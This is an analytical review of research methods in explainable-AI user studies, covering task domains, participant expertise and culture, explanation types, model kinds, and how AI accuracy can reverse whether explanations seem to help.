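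A language model could also read all 18,254 papers, as Moshkovitz and colleagues had one do for 617. They agreed with the model on 88% of the answers they checked, but this isn't enough to justify the approach yet. They checked only 25 answers, drawn at random from twenty different yes-or-no questions, so probably only one or two concerned user studies. Errors can greatly distort a count of something rare. If 110 of 1,000 papers have a user study, and a model is wrong 12% of the time whatever the right answer is, it would miss about 13 of the 110 and wrongly count about 107 of the others, so the team would report 20% instead of 11%. Researchers would need to check several hundred of the model's answers to the user-study question by hand, including many for papers it had marked as having no study.

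Whoever reads the papers should also record whether each one proposes an explanation method and whether it claims that the method helps people. If few of the papers that mention explainability test explanations on people, that could just be because many of them use standard tools for other purposes. Suh and colleagues' complaint would have much stronger support if user tests were also rare among papers that claim their method helps people.

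## The tasks and domains studied

Far more user studies use tasks about crime, illness, money or school than toy tasks such as choosing medicine for aliens or guessing the number of jelly beans in a picture. Critics often complain about toy tasks, but researchers more often simplify the situation in which people make decisions than the subject of those decisions.

### What the decisions are about

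Lai and colleagues sort the tasks in their review into nine groups. The last column shows how many papers they cite for each group, and some papers appear in several groups.

| Domain | Examples | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Law and civic | Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend; spotting high-risk calls to a child-maltreatment hotline | 12 |
| Medicine and healthcare | Diagnosing disease; assessing stroke patients' progress | 8 |
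| Finance and business | Approving loans; predicting rents | 15 |
| Education | Forecasting grades; answering LSAT questions | 7 |
| Leisure | Recommending music; playing chess | 13 |
| Professional | Deciding on a promotion; sorting emails by topic | 6 |
| Artificial | Choosing medicine for aliens; counting jelly beans | 9 |
| Generic (no particular application) | Recognising objects in photos; labelling reviews as positive or negative | 6 |
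| Other | Spotting fake hotel reviews; estimating the nutritional value of a meal | 12 |

Lai and colleagues conclude that most studies focus on high-stakes domains such as justice, medicine, finance and education, while some still use artificial and generic tasks. Their table supports a slightly weaker claim, since 34 of its 73 different papers (47%) have a task in one of those four domains. Fifteen (21%) have an artificial or generic task.

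In *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023) reviewed 127 papers from 2019 to 2022. In 67.7% of the studies, the researchers hadn't said how risky the task was. After adding the missing labels themselves, Salimzadeh and colleagues classed 54.8% of all tasks as low-stakes, 39.7% as high-stakes and 5.4% as both.

The two teams read different papers and also judged stakes differently. Lai and colleagues mostly judge stakes by domain, so they place house price prediction under finance, which they consider mainly high-stakes. Salimzadeh and colleagues judge each task separately and class house price prediction as low-stakes. Even so, they list three studies of nutrition prediction as high-stakes and describe another as low-risk.

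They also use "artificial" more broadly, for tasks with no clear real-world application. Around half of the moderately complex tasks were either artificial in this sense or didn't necessarily need a person. The complaint about toy tasks therefore applies to about one in eight of the papers in Lai and colleagues' table if "toy" means invented, and to many more, including some about money, if it means any decision that nobody needs help with.

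### Serious subjects in simplified conditions

In a typical study of reoffending, participants see a defendant's race, gender, age, number of earlier offences, charge, degree of charge and days in custody, and predict whether the defendant will reoffend within two years. They then see the model's prediction and give a final answer before moving on to the next defendant. Participants only make predictions, whereas a judge deciding on bail has to choose what to do, hears from lawyers, can ask questions, and may be able to release the defendant on conditions.

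Participants who make bail decisions in a study have nothing at stake, because the defendants' cases ended years ago and the dataset already contains the outcomes. Lai and colleagues cite an argument by Jacovi and colleagues that researchers can study trust only where people are vulnerable to the consequences. If that is right, a bail decision on a screen may be no better for studying trust than a task about jelly beans. Some researchers try to create stakes with a story. In one study that Salimzadeh and colleagues describe, participants approved or rejected requests to run software on company computers. The high-stakes version included a malicious hacker, and the low-stakes version offered a party invitation for good performance.

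Real decisions also develop over time. For example, a doctor may order a test and change the plan when the result arrives. In 95% of the tasks that Salimzadeh and colleagues coded, little or nothing about the information or the steps changed while the participant was deciding. When something did vary, often the only difference was that participants could choose whether and when to see the AI's recommendation.

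Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, point out that most studies show the AI's recommendation before participants have formed a view. Experts usually look at the raw data first and want the AI to confirm or challenge their opinion. Ziadeh and Knoche cite research in which people relied more on the recommendation when they saw it first, so this order could change a study's result.

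Raees and colleagues base their criticism of unrealistic decisions on 56 studies of reliance. They also call user engagement "a precious commodity" that takes effort, and people who click through fifty strangers' files have little reason to make that effort. Raees and Papangelis likewise criticise one-off experiments.

There is some evidence that the conditions affect results. Ziadeh and Knoche compared studies that did and did not find automation bias, the tendency to accept an AI's recommendation over one's own judgement:

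- Five studies that found it used Mechanical Turk workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge.
- Two more used people with relevant expertise, such as medical students, but gave them tasks they don't do in their work.
- Three used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of the bias.
- Four studies found no bias, and all four used experts on tasks from their own work.

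This makes ten studies with the bias, although Ziadeh and Knoche report nine. The pattern fits the idea that people check advice more carefully when the task matters to them. But real tasks and expert participants nearly always occurred together, so either could explain it. Most of the studies that found the bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging the present.

### Why so many studies are about reoffending

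Participants answer questions about reoffending or bail in eleven of the 73 papers in Lai and colleagues' table, and about a job promotion in only one. Researchers study reoffending and bail so often largely because they can download the data.

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to score how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation into bias in its scores, along with the records behind it. The records suit experiments well because each defendant is described by a few facts that anyone can read, and the outcome is known. Other public datasets on reoffending also exist. Lai and colleagues contrast this with hiring, which has few studies despite plenty of public worry about AI, and they attribute the shortage to a lack of datasets. A good hiring dataset would need both job applications and records of how well the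 people later did at work, and employers have little reason to publish either.

Salimzadeh and colleagues found similar reasoning in how researchers justified their choice of tasks. One team picked its task because the domain had plenty of datasets, and another because earlier studies had used the same task.

The dataset can also determine what participants are asked to predict. In several studies, they guess whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, because a popular dataset of American adults records income that way. Lai and colleagues call the threshold outdated and somewhat arbitrary, and few if any jobs seem to involve making this guess. The COMPAS records can show whether someone was arrested again, but not whether they committed a crime that the police never solved, so a model that predicts rearrest well may partly be predicting where the police patrol.

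Shared data would make studies more comparable if researchers also asked the same question, but even within this one topic the questions differ. Some teams asked whether the defendant would be rearrested within two years, some asked only about violent crime, and some set no time limit. Others asked for the chance of a new crime or a missed court date, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, or offered four possible outcomes of bail. Lai and colleagues suspect that the percentage scale makes the model's output harder to use. If so, an explanation could seem less helpful in one study than in another just because of the answer format.

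Their remedy is to work out which decisions the field needs to understand, and then build datasets for those.

### Four ways in which tasks differ

Domain is a poor guide to which findings will generalise, since medicine includes both diagnosing cancer and annotating notes. Lai and colleagues suggest describing each task on four dimensions instead:

- Risk is how much harm a wrong decision can do. It may be high, low or artificial.
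- Required expertise ranges from none to years of training.
- Subjectivity is about whether there is a right answer. A patient either has a balance disorder or doesn't, but whether a song recommendation is good depends on the listener, so a researcher can't simply score people's accuracy.
- Emulation versus discovery is about where the right answer comes from. In an emulation task, the AI copies a judgement that people already make well, such as whether a photo contains a horse. In a discovery task, a biological or social process determines the answer, and the model may find patterns that people miss.

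Here are the four dimensions applied to two tasks.

| Dimension | Finding prostate cancer on an MRI scan | Labelling a beer review as positive or negative |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | High: a missed tumour or a needless procedure | Low |
| Required expertise | Medical training | Being able to read English |
| Subjectivity | Low: the patient has cancer or doesn't | Low for most reviews, higher for mixed ones |
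| Emulation or discovery | Discovery | Emulation |

Even if highlighting the words or regions that mattered to the model makes people more accurate on the reviews, there are good reasons to doubt that it would do the same for the scans. Someone who sees "flat and stale" highlighted as evidence of a positive review can tell at once that the model is wrong. A radiologist who sees a highlighted patch of tissue may be unable to tell whether the model has found a sign that radiologists overlook or a quirk of the scanner. Lai and colleagues also suggest that improvements on emulation tasks may just mean that crowd workers made fewer careless mistakes. If so, highlights might not help a radiologist who is already paying attention.

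A disappointing result may not carry over to other tasks either. In the beer-review experiment, highlights gave no benefit beyond a confidence score, but people could see most of what was in the reviews for themselves. On a scan, highlights might point to something they hadn't noticed.

The two tasks differ in risk, expertise and the source of the right answer, so if studies of them disagreed, nobody could tell which difference was responsible. Risk and expertise usually go together, as Lai and colleagues note. Chess is an exception, because it requires a lot of expertise but a bad move harms nobody. A study comparing strong and weak chess players could show whether expertise changes the effect of explanations while the risk stays the same.

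### Counting complexity and classifying the analysis

Salimzadeh and colleagues wanted something they could count. They adapted a theory by Robert Wood that splits a task's complexity into three parts:

- Component complexity is the number of distinct pieces of information a person has to process. In the reoffending example there are seven facts and one prediction, so it is 8.
- Coordinative complexity is the number of steps. Making a first guess, reviewing the prediction and giving a final answer makes 3.
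- Dynamic complexity is how much the information or the steps change along the way, here 0.

The average task had a component complexity of 6.9. Salimzadeh and colleagues class scores below 5 as low, 5 to 9 as medium and above 9 as high, because psychologists estimate that people can hold about five to nine items in short-term memory. More than 93% of the low-complexity tasks were low-stakes and needed no special knowledge.

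They also count explanations as information. A counterfactual counts as two items because it tells people which facts to change and what to change them to. Adding a counterfactual to the reoffending task raises its component complexity from 8 to 10, which moves it from medium to high. The group with explanations is therefore doing a more complex task than the group without, and any benefit from the explanations has to outweigh the extra reading.

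The rest of the scheme works less well. Coordinative complexity counts each case that a participant judges as a step, so the beer-review experiment, which used 50 reviews, would score 50, while one study of medical diagnosis scores 1. This score reflects the length of the session more than the difficulty of the decision. A clinical decision about a child and a guess about the nutrients in a meal can also get the same component score. Salimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't capture stakes.

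They cite only three papers with tasks designed to account for complexity, and the results were mixed. In one, people and AI together did worse as the number of visible features rose. In another, more features made it harder for participants to notice the model's errors. In the third, complexity made no difference, apparently because participants learned as they went along.

Ziadeh and Knoche propose classifying studies by who is analysing the data, why, and what the data are like. The "why" includes diagnostic tasks, which concern the past or present and have conclusions that someone can verify, and prognostic tasks, which predict the future from incomplete data. Ziadeh and Knoche add a third type, inferential tasks, in which people try to explain something that has already happened, such as a decline in a hospital's results, without having all the relevant facts.

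These labels don't fully agree with the earlier ones. Ziadeh and Knoche use deciding whether a patient has cancer as an example of a diagnostic task, and they rate diagnostic tasks as low in both uncertainty and the knowledge needed. Lai and colleagues use detecting prostate cancer on an MRI scan as an example of discovery, where even doctors don't have access to the right answer. A reviewer would probably do better to record plainer facts, such as when the outcome becomes known and what information is missing.

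Their most practical suggestion concerns the severity of the cases. When a university applicant has outstanding or terrible grades, people may decide without looking at the explanation or even the prediction. They turn to explanations for the cases in the middle, where the evidence conflicts. Two admissions studies could therefore get different results just because one included more obvious cases. Ziadeh and Knoche found only one study that reported how severe its cases were.

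### In defence of alien medicine

Some researchers ask participants to treat imaginary aliens, and they have sensible reasons. If the patients were human, participants would differ in how much they knew about medicine, and some of what they knew would be wrong. No one has prior knowledge of imaginary symptoms and drugs. The researchers write the rules, so they know every right answer and can make the task as hard as they like. Another team can also soon repeat the experiment with any group of adults, which is easier than repeating one that needs oncologists.

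Lai and colleagues accept these advantages of accessibility and control but warn that the results may not generalise. One reason is that people often need prior knowledge to use an explanation. A radiologist, for example, needs it to see that a heatmap highlights an irrelevant part of a scan. Participants have no such knowledge about aliens, so this source of noise is gone, but they also lack the knowledge they would use to catch the AI's mistakes.

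Alien medicine works well for testing whether people can follow a rule with ten conditions as easily as one with three, since this mostly concerns reading and memory, but it works poorly for testing whether explanations help people reject bad advice. Researchers could partly fix this by first teaching participants different amounts of alien medicine, which would give them some knowledge while keeping it under the researchers' control.

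### An experiment on whether findings transfer

Buçinca and colleagues found that results from forward simulation didn't predict results on "actual" tasks, in which people make a decision with the AI's help. Salimzadeh and colleagues report that 86% of the studies they reviewed used actual tasks in this sense, though the decision could still be about something trivial, such as jelly beans.

To test artificial tasks directly, researchers would start with real medical cases that have known outcomes. They would make a second version with the names changed, so that fever becomes glowing antennae and each drug gets an invented name. Both versions would have the same number of facts, the same right answers, and an AI that made the same mistakes. The researchers would randomly assign participants from one pool to a version, and then to advice with or without an explanation.

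They would then need to compare the benefit of the explanation in the two versions, because the final accuracy could mislead them. Suppose that the results looked like this:

| Version | AI advice only | Advice and explanation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 70% | 78% | 8 points |
| Human | 76% | 78% | 2 points |

People with explanations did equally well in both versions, but most of the explanations' benefit disappeared when participants could use what they already knew. A researcher who ran only the alien version would have greatly overestimated how much the explanation helps.

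This would test only the subject matter. To test the conditions, the researchers would keep the human version and change one condition at a time, such as by having participants form an opinion before they see the advice or letting them order another test. Finally, they would repeat the experiment with doctors during their normal work.

Including four or five explanation methods instead of one would also be useful. Even if the benefits were larger with aliens, the two versions might rank the methods in the same order, and researchers could then use the cheaper alien task to choose which methods to test with doctors. If the order differed, they would risk discarding the method that would help doctors most.

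## Who takes part

Many tasks in user studies need expertise, but Lai and colleagues found that "experts are seldom the subjects of study". Ideally, judges would take part in studies of bail and radiologists in studies of X-rays. Both are busy and expensive, so researchers often recruit crowd workers instead, and it is unclear how far the results apply to the professionals. The shortage of experts is much worse in some areas than in others, and most healthcare studies do involve people with medical training.

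### Few experts in some reviews, few laypeople in others

Most studies of whether people follow AI advice when they should use lay participants. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay users or crowd workers. The studies were fairly large, averaging about 309 people, but 45% used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. About half of the papers acknowledge such limitations. Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed studies of AI help with data analysis and found that only 12 of 41 papers reported tests with the domain experts the system was meant for.

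The review of interactive information systems by Zhang and colleagues seems to show the opposite. Of its 121 studies, 57 reported what participants knew about the subject, and 35 of those 57 (61%) used domain experts. But that percentage may be too high, because researchers who recruit experts will almost certainly mention it, while those who recruit lay participants may see no reason to describe what they know. If the other 64 studies all used lay participants, the share with experts is 35 of 121, or 29%, the same share that Ziadeh and Knoche found. Another 18 studies had participants with varying levels of knowledge, so the share with at least some experts could be as high as 44%. The samples were also smaller than in the reliance research, ranging from 3 to 680 people, and 81 of the 121 studies had fewer than 100.

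Healthcare studies recruit different participants. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found that 75 of the 82 studies they reviewed mainly involved people with formal medical training, including students and residents, and 56 included clinicians with substantial practical experience. The share is this high partly because they excluded 18 papers whose participants had no relevant knowledge, such as laypeople assessing predictions of breast cancer. Including those papers would still leave 75 of 100. However, the studies were small, with an average of 34.5 participants, about a ninth of the average in the reliance research. About half of the quantitative studies had 16 or fewer.

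The samples are smaller still in *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts* (Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 42 papers. Most involved up to ten specialists who looked at up to ten cases each, which gives at most 100 judgements per condition, compared with about 5,000 in the beer-review experiment. In 24 of the 42 papers, the specialists made no decisions about patients and only did tasks such as rating the quality of the explanations.

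Some reviewers decide in advance to include only studies with a certain type of participant. Babakov and colleagues accepted only evaluations by medical professionals. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of how researchers pay participants, included only studies that used crowd workers.

| Review | Studies covered | Who took part | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raees and Papangelis | Appropriate reliance on AI advice | Lay users or crowd workers in 20 of 22 | Mean 309 |
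| Ziadeh and Knoche | AI help with data analysis | Target domain experts in 12 of 41 | Not given |
| Zhang and colleagues | Explanations in information systems | Domain experts in 35 of 121; no information for 64 | Mean 95 |
| Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues | Healthcare | Mainly medically trained people in 75 of 82 | Mean 34.5 |
| Babakov and colleagues | Evaluations by medical professionals | Medical professionals in all 42, by rule | Mostly up to 10 |

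Lay participants are sometimes the right choice. People who receive film recommendations or have loan applications refused are usually laypeople, so studies of explanations for them should recruit laypeople. Healthcare studies often leave out patients. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found only three studies of how people with a particular condition used the explanations. Reviewers therefore need to check whether participants resemble the intended users, which they can do by counting experts only if the system is meant for experts.

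### How a shortage of experts changes the design

Just over half of the user studies that Rong and colleagues surveyed used between-subjects designs, which show each person only one condition. The largest of these had 1,250 participants across five conditions. Researchers with few participants tend to choose within-subjects designs, as did one team with five radiologists and another with fourteen medical professionals. Rong and colleagues also cite a review of 73 sources on expert users, most of which had five to ten experts.

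Suppose four radiologists would diagnose 70%, 76%, 84% and 90% of cases correctly without an explanation, and an explanation would add 4 points for each of them. In a between-subjects study, two of them see explanations and two don't. If the weaker two see them, they average 77% against 87% for the others, and the explanations seem to do harm. If the stronger two see them, they average 91% against 73%, and the explanations seem to add 18 points. In a within-subjects study, each radiologist works both with and without explanations, so researchers can measure the 4-point gain directly. With hundreds of crowd workers in each group, random assignment mostly evens out differences in ability, so researchers who use lay participants can use the simpler between-subjects design.

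The within-subjects design has its own problems. A radiologist who has diagnosed a scan can't see it afresh, so researchers need a second set of equally difficult scans. Learning can also carry over between conditions. If the highlights reveal that the model often mistakes scanner marks for disease, a radiologist will distrust it near such marks for the rest of the session, even without highlights. The study then underestimates the benefit of the explanation. Researchers can vary the order of the conditions, but this spreads the carryover across them without removing it.

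A shortage of experts also limits how many conditions a study can have. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports one experiment on diagnosing skin disease with dermatology doctors and trainees, and another on the card game blackjack with 104 people, mostly university staff and students. The dermatology participants were split into two groups and the blackjack players into eight. Only the blackjack experiment included a group without explanations and compared accurate and inaccurate models. The dermatology experiment, though more realistic, therefore couldn't show whether having explanations was better than having none.

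Laypeople can be hard to find too. One study in Rong and colleagues' survey needed school pupils and had 12 per condition. But when anyone can take part, even within-subjects studies can be large: one had 740 participants.

### What papers leave out about their participants

Of the 128 papers in which Suh and colleagues found a test on people, 13 don't give the number of participants and three give only an approximate number. Many also omit the participants' expertise, education, workplace or relationship to the researchers. That relationship matters because colleagues may want to be kind about a method. Of the 42 medical papers that Babakov and colleagues reviewed, 38 don't discuss payment. One of the other four rewarded participants with co-authorship, which gave them a stake in the paper. In 29 of the 42, it is also unclear whether the study took place online or in person.

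Studies also often omit basic demographic facts. In Zhang and colleagues' review, 61 of the 121 studies didn't report participants' ages, and only 56 reported gender. Only 34 reported what participants knew about AI, and the review's breakdown of these is inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues count 22 studies whose participants had a single level of knowledge, but then list 4 with participants who had no AI knowledge, 12 with novices and 27 with experts, which makes 43. Finding out how often AI experts take part would therefore require checking the original papers.

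Knowledge of AI can change how someone interprets an explanation. A doctor who has worked with image models knows that a heatmap shows what affected the model's output, while a colleague without that experience might take it as a map of the disease. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues identified 116 groups of participants, of which only nine had knowledge of both medicine and AI. For most groups, the papers didn't report participants' knowledge of AI.

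"Expert" is therefore too vague a label. Lai and colleagues recommend a framework by Suresh and colleagues that records the subject separately from how a person came to know it. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues use it to distinguish three kinds of knowledge:

- Formal knowledge comes from education. A medical student has it.
- Instrumental knowledge comes from practice, such as years of treating diabetes.
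- Personal knowledge comes from experience outside formal training or professional practice, such as having diabetes.

When reviewers classify participants only as "expert" or "lay", either label is misleading for students. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tested explanations of cancer-risk predictions on the general public, who represented patients, and on medical students, who represented practitioners. The students were probably a closer match to doctors than crowd workers would have been, but they were still substitutes.

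Ziadeh and Knoche report that most studies that measure expertise just ask participants to rate their own. They prefer facts that others can compare, such as years of experience, job role or certificates. Collecting these would take only a few extra questions.

### Western participants, general conclusions

Papers also often omit the participants' country. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 206 papers with user studies published between 2012 and mid-2022, excluding studies with five or fewer participants. They recorded each sample's country or region as a rough indicator of culture, then labelled the sample as WEIRD (from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries), non-WEIRD or mixed.

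The reviewers also recorded how broadly researchers stated their conclusions. A paper counted as restricted if its claims stayed with the people studied, for example by using the past tense or phrases like "our participants". It counted as unrestricted if it contained even one claim about people in general, such as "users prefer X". The two reviewers coded the papers independently, and two other researchers who didn't know about the project checked the scope of the conclusions in a quarter of them. Agreement was substantial both between the reviewers and with the outside researchers.

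Of the 206 papers, 99 gave no cultural information. Among the other 107, 87 (81%) had only WEIRD participants, 11 had mixed samples and 9 had only non-WEIRD participants. The United States appeared in 53 papers, the United Kingdom in 13 and Germany in 12. The share of all 206 papers with only WEIRD participants could be anywhere from 42% to 90%, depending on who took part in the 99 studies that gave no cultural information. It is probably towards the upper end, since 60 of the 206 papers used Mechanical Turk and, according to research that Peters and Carman cite, about 80% of its workers are in the United States.

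Of the 107 papers, 75 (70%) drew unrestricted conclusions. Peters and Carman found no significant relationship between how varied a paper's sample was and whether it drew such conclusions; 63 of 87 papers with WEIRD samples did, as did 7 of 11 with mixed samples and 5 of 9 with non-WEIRD samples. Of 34 reviews of user studies, 32 didn't comment on the dominance of WEIRD samples, and 28 made unrestricted claims themselves.

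The 70% figure probably overstates how many researchers believe that their results hold everywhere. "Users prefer X" is common shorthand, and a paper that contains it counts as unrestricted even if its other claims are carefully limited. But readers take such sentences literally, especially when they read only the abstract.

The more important uncertainty is whether culture changes how people respond to AI explanations. Peters and Carman argue that it may. Psychologists have found that people in the United States tend to explain behaviour by someone's character or beliefs, while people in countries such as India, Korea and China refer more to roles, norms and circumstances. For example, an American might say that a nurse is helping a patient because she is kind, while someone in India might say that it is her job. Peters and Carman think that most AI explanations resemble the American kind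 because they cite factors inside the model. They found such explanations in 183 of the 206 papers.

This analogy works for a system that tells users what it "thinks", but less well for feature attribution. An explanation that lists missed payments and debt describes the applicant's circumstances, so it might seem natural to someone who prefers to explain things by circumstances. Peters and Carman accept that the effect on responses to AI is unknown, and none of the 206 papers examined it. An experiment could test this fairly cheaply by showing both styles of explanation to lay participants recruited online in several countries.

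### Whether lay participants can stand in for experts

The most direct evidence comes from researchers who gave the same task to domain experts and crowd workers. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), experts in one experiment and Mechanical Turk workers in another inspected factory products for defects with an AI's help, either with or without explanations. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of defective products people catch and the share of good products they pass, so nobody can score well by passing everything. Explanations raised it by 7.7 percentage points for the experts and 6.3 points for the crowd workers.

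The researchers had thought that crowd workers might lack the knowledge to use the explanations, but a study with only crowd workers would have found an effect in the right direction and of nearly the right size. This is encouraging for anyone who can't recruit professionals, but the result comes from only one task. That task may also be a favourable one, since recognising a scratch takes less training than recognising a tumour.

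*AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that, when making tutoring decisions, novices tended to follow the AI even when it was wrong, while experts too often rejected correct advice. The novices were more accurate overall because the AI was right 80% of the time. In most conditions, people with the AI still did worse than the AI alone.

The ranking of novices and experts could easily change with a less accurate AI. Suppose that the task is a choice between two answers, so people who reject wrong advice get the right answer. Suppose also that novices accept 90% of all advice, while experts accept 70% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice.

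| AI accuracy | Novices' accuracy | Experts' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 65% |

Each group behaves the same way in the second row as it did in the first, but the experts now do much better than the novices. A researcher who used novices to predict how experts would handle the AI would overestimate the experts' over-reliance and underestimate their under-reliance, and might propose a remedy for the wrong problem. For example, an interface that makes people more sceptical could help the novices but make the experts perform worse.

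Novices and experts may also differ in their opinions of explanations. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), novices rated the explanations more positively than experts did, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). The experts were more critical of missing detail. In *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024), non-specialists treated explanations as a source of knowledge, while experts compared them with what they already knew and judged whether the model fitted real life. The non-specialists suggested ways to make the explanations easier to use, and the experts commented on the quality of the dataset. Lay participants could therefore help researchers find confusing charts, but they may not notice explanations that make no medical sense.

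These comparisons leave open why the groups differ. Doctors know more medicine than crowd workers, but they also have different training, responsibilities and attitudes to advice. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), researchers separated some of these by giving doctors and students three tasks and controlling who knew what:

| Task | Students | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Telling male from female monarch butterflies | Taught | Not taught |
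| Telling monarch from viceroy butterflies | Taught | Taught |
| Telling two lung conditions apart on X-rays | No medical training | Learned at medical school |

In the first task, the students are the experts and the doctors are the laypeople. If task knowledge is what matters, the students should respond to explanations in that task much as the doctors do on the X-rays, and the two groups should respond alike in the second task, where both have had the same lesson. Researchers could then teach lay participants a task instead of searching for professionals. If the doctors still respond differently in the second task, something else about being a doctor matters, which an hour of training won't provide.

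## The explanations, the models and how accurate the AI is

Reviewers usually record which explanations participants saw, and often what kind of model produced them, but they seldom record how often the AI was right. Accuracy alone can determine whether explanations seem to help, so two teams that give the same task to similar people can get opposite results because one team's AI is right more often.

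### Feature attribution is the most common explanation

Local feature attribution ranks first in both of the large reviews that list explanation methods. Local scores show how much each input contributed to a single prediction, such as one refused loan, while global scores show how much each input matters to the model overall. The table shows how many papers each review cites for each method, and a paper can appear in several rows.

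| Explanation | Rong and colleagues | Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Local feature attribution | 33 | 30 |
| Global feature attribution | 5 | 4 |
| Similar or typical examples for a prediction | 7 | 11 |
| Counterfactuals | 4 | 6 |
| Rules | Under "other" | 7 |
| Concepts | 8 | Not listed |
| Natural language | Not listed | 4 |

Many studies don't use feature attribution. About 40 of the papers that Rong and colleagues cite fall under "other", which includes explanations from recommender systems and new kinds of interface.

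Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar ranking in a newer review, *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*. They analysed 107 experiments, found by searching 20 journals and conferences up to May 2025 and following references. Explanations of why the AI gave its answer, including feature attribution, were the most common, followed by similar examples. Explanations of why the AI didn't give some other answer were rare. Nearly all the experiments tested one type of explanation at a time, so there is little evidence on whether, say, a heatmap and a similar past case work better together.

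Researchers can produce and display feature attributions in many ways. In *How explainable AI affects human performance*, Romy Müller reviewed 68 studies of heatmaps on images. Of these, 57% used Grad-CAM, which uses signals from inside an image network to estimate which regions raised the score for a given answer. SmoothGrad appeared in 21%, and half of the studies used more than one technique. Some displayed the result as a coloured heatmap and others as outlines, boxes or a partly blurred image. Müller concluded that these choices had surprisingly little effect on people's performance. Reviewers can therefore probably group these techniques together without losing much, at least for images. That doesn't justify grouping heatmaps with counterfactuals, which give people a different kind of information.

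### Simple models, deep networks and scripts

The AI in a user study is often much simpler than the systems that made people worry about explainability. In the papers that Lai and colleagues reviewed, published up to 2021, "shallow" models such as linear regression and decision trees outnumbered deep neural networks by 36 papers to 20. (Removing their mistaken entry for the beer-review experiment makes it 35.)

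Shallow models are easier to train and debug than deep networks, and can be about as accurate when there are only a few inputs. Some are also easy to explain. A linear model of loan risk has one coefficient for each input, and multiplying it by the applicant's value for that input gives the input's exact contribution to the score. Of the 30 papers with local feature attribution, 16 took their attribution scores from coefficients. For a deep network, researchers normally need a separate technique such as LIME, which approximates the network with a simpler model. A user study with linear regression can therefore show how people use an exact explanation, but not whether they would notice a bad approximation.

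In another 11 papers there was no model. The researchers wrote the AI's outputs by hand and presented them as if they came from a working system, which is known as a Wizard of Oz study. This saves the work of building a model and lets the researchers choose how often the AI is wrong, what kinds of mistakes it makes and how the explanation looks.

Lai and colleagues warn that realistic scripts for an AI's advice are hard to write. A real medical model might fail mostly on scans from one type of machine, while a researcher inventing mistakes might scatter them at random or make them obvious. People reject obvious errors more readily than subtle ones, so whoever writes the script partly decides how much wrong advice participants will accept.

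*Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2023), a later review, covers 105 studies of decisions made with AI help, not all of which involved explanations. Deep networks had caught up with shallow models, with 32 studies using only a deep network, 32 using only a shallow model and two using both. The other 39 used a mock-up. The apparent rise of deep networks may not be a real trend, because the two reviews collected and classified papers differently.

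The type of AI also varied with the subject:

| Domain | Studies | Mock-up | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial tasks | 14 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Finance and business | 13 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Healthcare | 26 | 5 | 6 | 15 |

This pattern has practical reasons, since loan files are tables of numbers, which suit shallow models, while scans usually need deep networks. But if explanations worked in a study about imaginary aliens and failed in one about X-rays, the task, the participants or the AI could explain the difference, and a reviewer who recorded only the domain might attribute it to the wrong one.

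Researchers still use scripted AI. Reinhard and colleagues report that many of the 107 experiments they reviewed used written scenarios, mock-ups or Wizard of Oz systems, partly to control accuracy, and that only a few used working AI. They don't give exact numbers.

### Hardly any experiments on generative AI

Reinhard and colleagues also found that experiments had hardly begun to cover generative AI, such as ChatGPT, or AI agents to which people delegate whole tasks. Most existing research concerns decision support and recommender systems.

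Findings from those systems may not apply to chatbots or to systems with several agents. A loan model picks one of two answers and the researchers choose the explanation, whereas a chatbot writes both the answer and the reasons for it, in persuasive language, and may make up facts in either. Users can also keep asking for explanations, so two participants in the same condition may read quite different ones. That is realistic, but it makes the cause of any difference in their decisions hard to identify. When several agents work together, a person might get a heatmap from one and a counterfactual from another, and almost no studies have tested such combinations.

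This gap may already be smaller than the review suggests. Reinhard and colleagues finished searching almost a year before publication. They also chose outlets in information systems and human-computer interaction, so they could easily have missed user studies presented at machine-learning conferences.

### Why AI accuracy can reverse a result

In the earlier example of novices and experts, a less accurate AI reversed the ranking of the two groups. It can reverse the apparent effect of explanations in the same way. On a task with two possible answers, let

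- p be AI accuracy,
- a be the share of correct advice that people accept, and
- b be the share of wrong advice that people accept.

People reach the right answer either by accepting correct advice, which happens in p·a of all cases, or by rejecting wrong advice, which happens in (1 − p)(1 − b) of them. So

final accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

Suppose that people without explanations accept 90% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice. Suppose also that explanations make both kinds of advice more convincing, so these rates rise to 95% and 70%.

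| AI accuracy | Without explanations | With explanations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 + 0.04 = 85% | 0.855 + 0.03 = 88.5% | +3.5 points |
| 60% | 0.54 + 0.16 = 70% | 0.57 + 0.12 = 69% | −1 point |

A team using the more accurate AI would report that explanations help, and a team using the less accurate one would report that they do slight harm, even though participants in both studies responded to the explanations in exactly the same way.

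Explanations gain 0.05 when the AI is right and lose 0.10 when it is wrong, so they break even when 0.05p = 0.10(1 − p), where p is the AI's accuracy. This gives p = 2/3. The beer-review experiment, with an AI accuracy of 84%, would fall above that threshold, and its LSAT questions, at 65%, would fall just below it.

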